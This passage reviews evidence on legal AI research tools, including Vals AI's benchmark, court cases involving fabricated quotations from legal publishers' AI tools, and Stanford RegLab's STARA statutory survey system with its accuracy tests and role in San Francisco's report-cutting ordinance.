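The October 2025 test by Vals AI is the sort of comparison the researchers had asked for. Vals AI put 200 questions on US law to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and human lawyers, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Several large law firms helped write the questions. The specialist products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, level with ChatGPT's 80% and above the lawyers. All the AI products did worse on questions that compared the law of many states, where accuracy fell by 14 points.

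These scores are not directly comparable with the Stanford results, because Vals AI counted an answer as accurate if it was substantially correct, while the Stanford graders failed an answer for any false statement. In the Vals test, a general chatbot with a search engine was about as accurate as products built on legal databases. LLRX argues that the specialist products still have better sources, which matters to anyone who has to cite them in court.

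Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis, the two companies that dominate the market, took part, so the most thorough independent comparison of legal research tools has no scores for their products. Thomson Reuters had entered CoCounsel in Vals AI's February 2025 report, but LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists only other tasks in that report, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. LexisNexis had withdrawn from it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that independent tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each test covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) covers Westlaw and Lexis, but on the narrower task of surveying state statutes.

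Recent evidence about the two market leaders in case law research comes mostly from users and courts. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one lawyer complained that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. When the lawyer asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, for example, the cited case did not support the assistant's answer. This is one person's experience, but it is the kind of error the Stanford graders called misgrounded.

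The clearest court case is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). A court-appointed defence lawyer had used CoCounsel to draft two appeal briefs, and the judges became suspicious when they saw that one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs cited real authorities but contained three quotations that appear in none of them. They also misreported an earlier case, in which the court had upheld a heavier sentence, as a reversal. The lawyer admitted failing to check the draft. The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It cited Magesh and colleagues for the warning that lawyers need to understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher.

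CoCounsel was drafting a brief in that case, not answering a research question. Demir reports a similar case from October 2026, in which a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools, not only those from legal publishers.

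## An AI system for statutes, checked against human surveys

Magesh's third main paper is about the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which Magesh helped build. It produces lists of legal provisions, which lawyers call statutory surveys. Surani and colleagues compared its results with three surveys compiled by people. STARA found at least 99.5% of the entries in each, along with many provisions that they lacked. In a harder 2026 test, from a paper Magesh did not co-write, STARA correctly answered 83% of questions about state unemployment insurance law, well ahead of the Westlaw and Lexis tools, although the lab was testing its own system.

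### Why statutes are hard to search

In 1982 the US Department of Justice tried to count federal crimes, hoping to persuade Congress to revise the criminal code. After two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000. The American Bar Association ran a computer search in 1998 and concluded that the number was probably much higher. In 2019, researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center searched the code for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned" and found 1,469 criminal provisions. Such a search misses any offence that Congress worded differently.

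The US Code runs to about 33 million words, and many of its provisions are fragments that make no sense alone. For example, one item in the title on foreign relations mentions savings from moving agencies into "the Corporation". To understand it, a reader needs the opening words of the paragraph above, which show that the item is part of a plan the President must send to Congress, and a separate provision that identifies the corporation. When Surani and colleagues tried an ordinary retrieval system on this item, it returned the neighbouring text but neither of those two passages.

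### How STARA reads a code

STARA begins by splitting the code into its smallest numbered units and recording which unit sits inside which. It then merges or divides these units into chunks of about 1,000 words. The researchers had found that a large language model (LLM) often lacked context for chunks under 100 words and became unreliable on those over 2,000.

Next, STARA adds context to each chunk, including the headings above it, definitions of the terms it uses, the start of any sentence it continues, and later text that modifies it. For example, section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for "purposes of this Chapter 41", so a program that read another section of the chapter by itself could misunderstand those terms. STARA extracts each definition from section 41.4, uses the words "this Chapter 41" to determine how far it applies, and attaches it to the chunks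 in that chapter that use the term.

The user then describes what to look for and can add examples of relevant and irrelevant provisions. An LLM turns the description into detailed criteria. A search for San Francisco's commissions, for example, had to separate provisions that create a commission from the many that only mention one. A broad keyword filter cuts the code down to several thousand candidates. Users can turn the filter off and search everything, but this costs more.

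Finally, an LLM (Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters) reads each candidate with its added context, decides whether it meets the criteria and generates an explanation. It also extracts details the user asked for, such as the penalty for a crime. STARA checks every candidate, unlike retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which usually answers from a small set of retrieved passages.

### Measuring accuracy with an incomplete answer key

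Recall is the share of relevant provisions that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Both are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the relevant provisions. The Clerk of the House of Representatives lists 1,449 sections of the US Code that require reports to Congress, and STARA flagged 6,814. If the researchers had treated the Clerk's list as complete, they would have put STARA's precision at about 21% and counted every new discovery as a mistake.

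For each search, they instead checked by hand a random sample of 50 provisions that STARA had found. To measure recall, they removed repealed, expired and moved provisions from the human list and calculated the share of the remaining provisions that STARA had found. They also reviewed each apparent miss, in case the list was wrong.

| Search | On the human list | New finds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
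| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

(One chart in the paper gives 34 new commissions, but the text and the published list of 144 fit 33.)

The new finds for the two federal searches are STARA's total minus the number on the human list, so they include STARA's mistakes. At 96% precision, about 270 of the 6,814 sections on reports would be wrong, nearly all of them among the new finds. The precision estimate comes from a sample of only 50, so the number of wrong sections could plausibly be under 100 or as high as 900. Even with 900 wrong, STARA would have found thousands of sections missing from the Clerk's list.

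The recall figures are less secure because they rest on the assumption that the provisions people missed are no harder for STARA to find than the ones people listed. But the 2019 count of crimes relied on keywords, as does STARA's filter, and both may miss the same unusually worded offences. Surani and colleagues acknowledge this.

The result for crimes also doesn't settle how many federal crimes there are, the question the Justice Department couldn't answer. STARA's 1,983 criminal provisions are sections of the code, and one section can create several crimes. An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 because it had counted some sections more than once. One section can also contain several requirements for reports to Congress, and Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* lists 10,954 separate requirements in those 6,814 sections.

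The researchers used the list of reports to check whether agencies were obeying a 2022 law on publishing them. Of 1,119 reports that STARA identified as subject to the law, only 42 were on GovInfo, the official site for them. The researchers looked elsewhere online for 55 of the missing reports and found 12. Some of the reports serve little purpose. The Federal Reserve still reports every year on a $1 coin programme, although the government had stopped making the coins for circulation by 2012 and the Fed has asked Congress to drop the requirement.

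The San Francisco search took STARA 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing. Two city employees who spent about two hours searching part of the code found 21 and 30 of the 35 known commissions in that part. The researchers estimate from the employees' pace that a full manual search would take 8.5 to 13 hours and cost about $3,000. The $0.86 excludes the cost of building STARA and checking its results, and $3,000 seems high for that many hours of work.

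### Comparison with other AI tools

Surani and colleagues also tested three commercial products on the search for federal crimes. They ran each product three times and kept the run that found the most known provisions.

| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14.4% |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 113 | 41.5% | 7.2% |
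| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88.1% | 4.4% |

Westlaw's tool also cited 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of what it returned, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The comparison with Google and OpenAI is rather lopsided because their products gather some sources and write a report, and unsurprisingly stop long before listing 1,500 provisions.

To see more clearly what STARA's design adds, the researchers ran a second experiment using the same LLM without the rewritten criteria or the added context. Recall was already 99%, but precision was only 58% because the model kept misclassifying civil penalties and disciplinary rules as crimes. The rewritten criteria raised precision to 76%, and adding the missing beginnings and ends of sentences raised it to 96%. The high recall therefore came mostly from checking every candidate, and the high precision mostly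 from the added context. Extracting details remained harder, and even the full system described the offence, its severity and the penalty completely and correctly in only 76% of the cases checked.

### San Francisco's reporting requirements

RegLab's search of San Francisco's laws found 528 reports that city staff had to write. Surani and colleagues note in their policy brief that the number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce grew by about 10%. The legislation that the City Attorney introduced in June 2025 would have deleted or merged 174 of the reports, about 36% of those the city could amend, according to the Daily Journal. The 174 included a report every two years on newspaper racks and a quarterly Redevelopment Agency report required by a rule about 80 years old.

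The proposal took another year to reach a vote, and by then it was 362 pages long. Mission Local (2026) reported that city lawyers had reviewed what the AI found by hand, but several members of the Board of Supervisors said they could not understand all the changes. The board postponed its vote from June 30 to July 14. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out what the ordinance changed. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, objected that two days were not enough to review and summarise the ordinance, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

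The supervisors restored several reports before voting, including one on sexual harassment complaints against city departments. They also removed a section on equal pay reports because an earlier ordinance had already abolished those reports, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board then passed the ordinance 7 to 4 and gave it final approval on July 21. The ordinance eliminates some 140 reports, about a third of those the city's code required.

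The critics mostly objected to the size of the bill and to what it cut. Supervisor Jackie Fielder, for example, opposed auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, Mission Local reported. STARA can find such a requirement, but whether the city still needs it is a political question. Because the tool finds requirements with little effort, it also made it easier to write a bill too long for legislators to check comfortably.

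### The 2026 test on unemployment insurance law

Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, a March 2026 study by Mohamed Afane, Emaan Hariri, Derek Ouyang and Daniel Ho, used the lawyers' tables as the answer key for 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. The study tested STARA, the survey tools in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, and the best ordinary RAG system from an earlier study.

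| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Best earlier RAG system | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 0.81 |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 0.91 |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so a system scores well only if both are high. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. Both had a lower F1 than a program that always answers yes.

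The corrected figure comes from a review of STARA's apparent mistakes. In 181 cases, STARA had reported a law that the government's tables lacked. The researchers read the statutes and decided that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. Many of the cases concerned when a state may waive repayment of benefits it overpaid. For California, for instance, the Department of Labor listed only financial hardship as a ground for a waiver, but the state's code also allows one when an employer induced the overpayment.

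Ho and Ouyang both work at RegLab, so the lab was testing its own tool and helping to decide which of the tool's apparent errors were real. Outsiders can read the statute behind each decision, which makes the corrections easier to trust. Repeating the whole test would be harder, because RegLab says STARA is in closed beta and outsiders have to ask for access.

The researchers corrected the answer key only for STARA, so the fair comparison uses the uncorrected scores, which are 83% for STARA, 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw AI. Correcting the key for all three systems would probably not change the ranking. The same 135 corrections could raise Westlaw AI's accuracy by at most eight points, to about 66%, and Lexis+ AI might lose ground because it usually answered no. Westlaw AI may also have found other laws that the government missed. But when the researchers checked 47 of its apparent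 false positives, on three types of question, only 5 were right. At that rate, about 60 of its 596 false positives would be right, far too few to catch up with STARA.

Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the background that normally accompanied each question. Its score fairly measures the product as customers used it, but not what the underlying system could do with full instructions. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters and received the full background. Its accuracy on a set of 24 questions rose from 66% to 83% when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. The commercial tools were much faster. Their vendors advertise fifty-state surveys in minutes, while STARA needed about 17 hours to answer five questions for every state, or less when it ran several tasks at once.

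STARA's recall before correction was 87%, lower than in the 2025 tests. The questions were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the drop is a reason to doubt that STARA finds more than 99% of relevant provisions in general. Of its 69 misses, 24 came from two questions, and the researchers partly blame the keyword filter, which sometimes discarded laws with unusual wording before they reached the LLM. Some other misses were rules that states had set by regulation, and STARA did not search regulations in this test. No one rechecked the cases where both STARA and the government found no law, so the corrected recall of 89% may also be too high.

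STARA also sometimes presented old law as current. For Michigan, it returned a method of calculating weekly benefits from a rule that covers only claims for benefit years that began before October 2000. The researchers point out that the question left open whether expired rules should count. But most people asking how a state calculates benefits would want the current method, and they would need to check the dates of the rules STARA cites.
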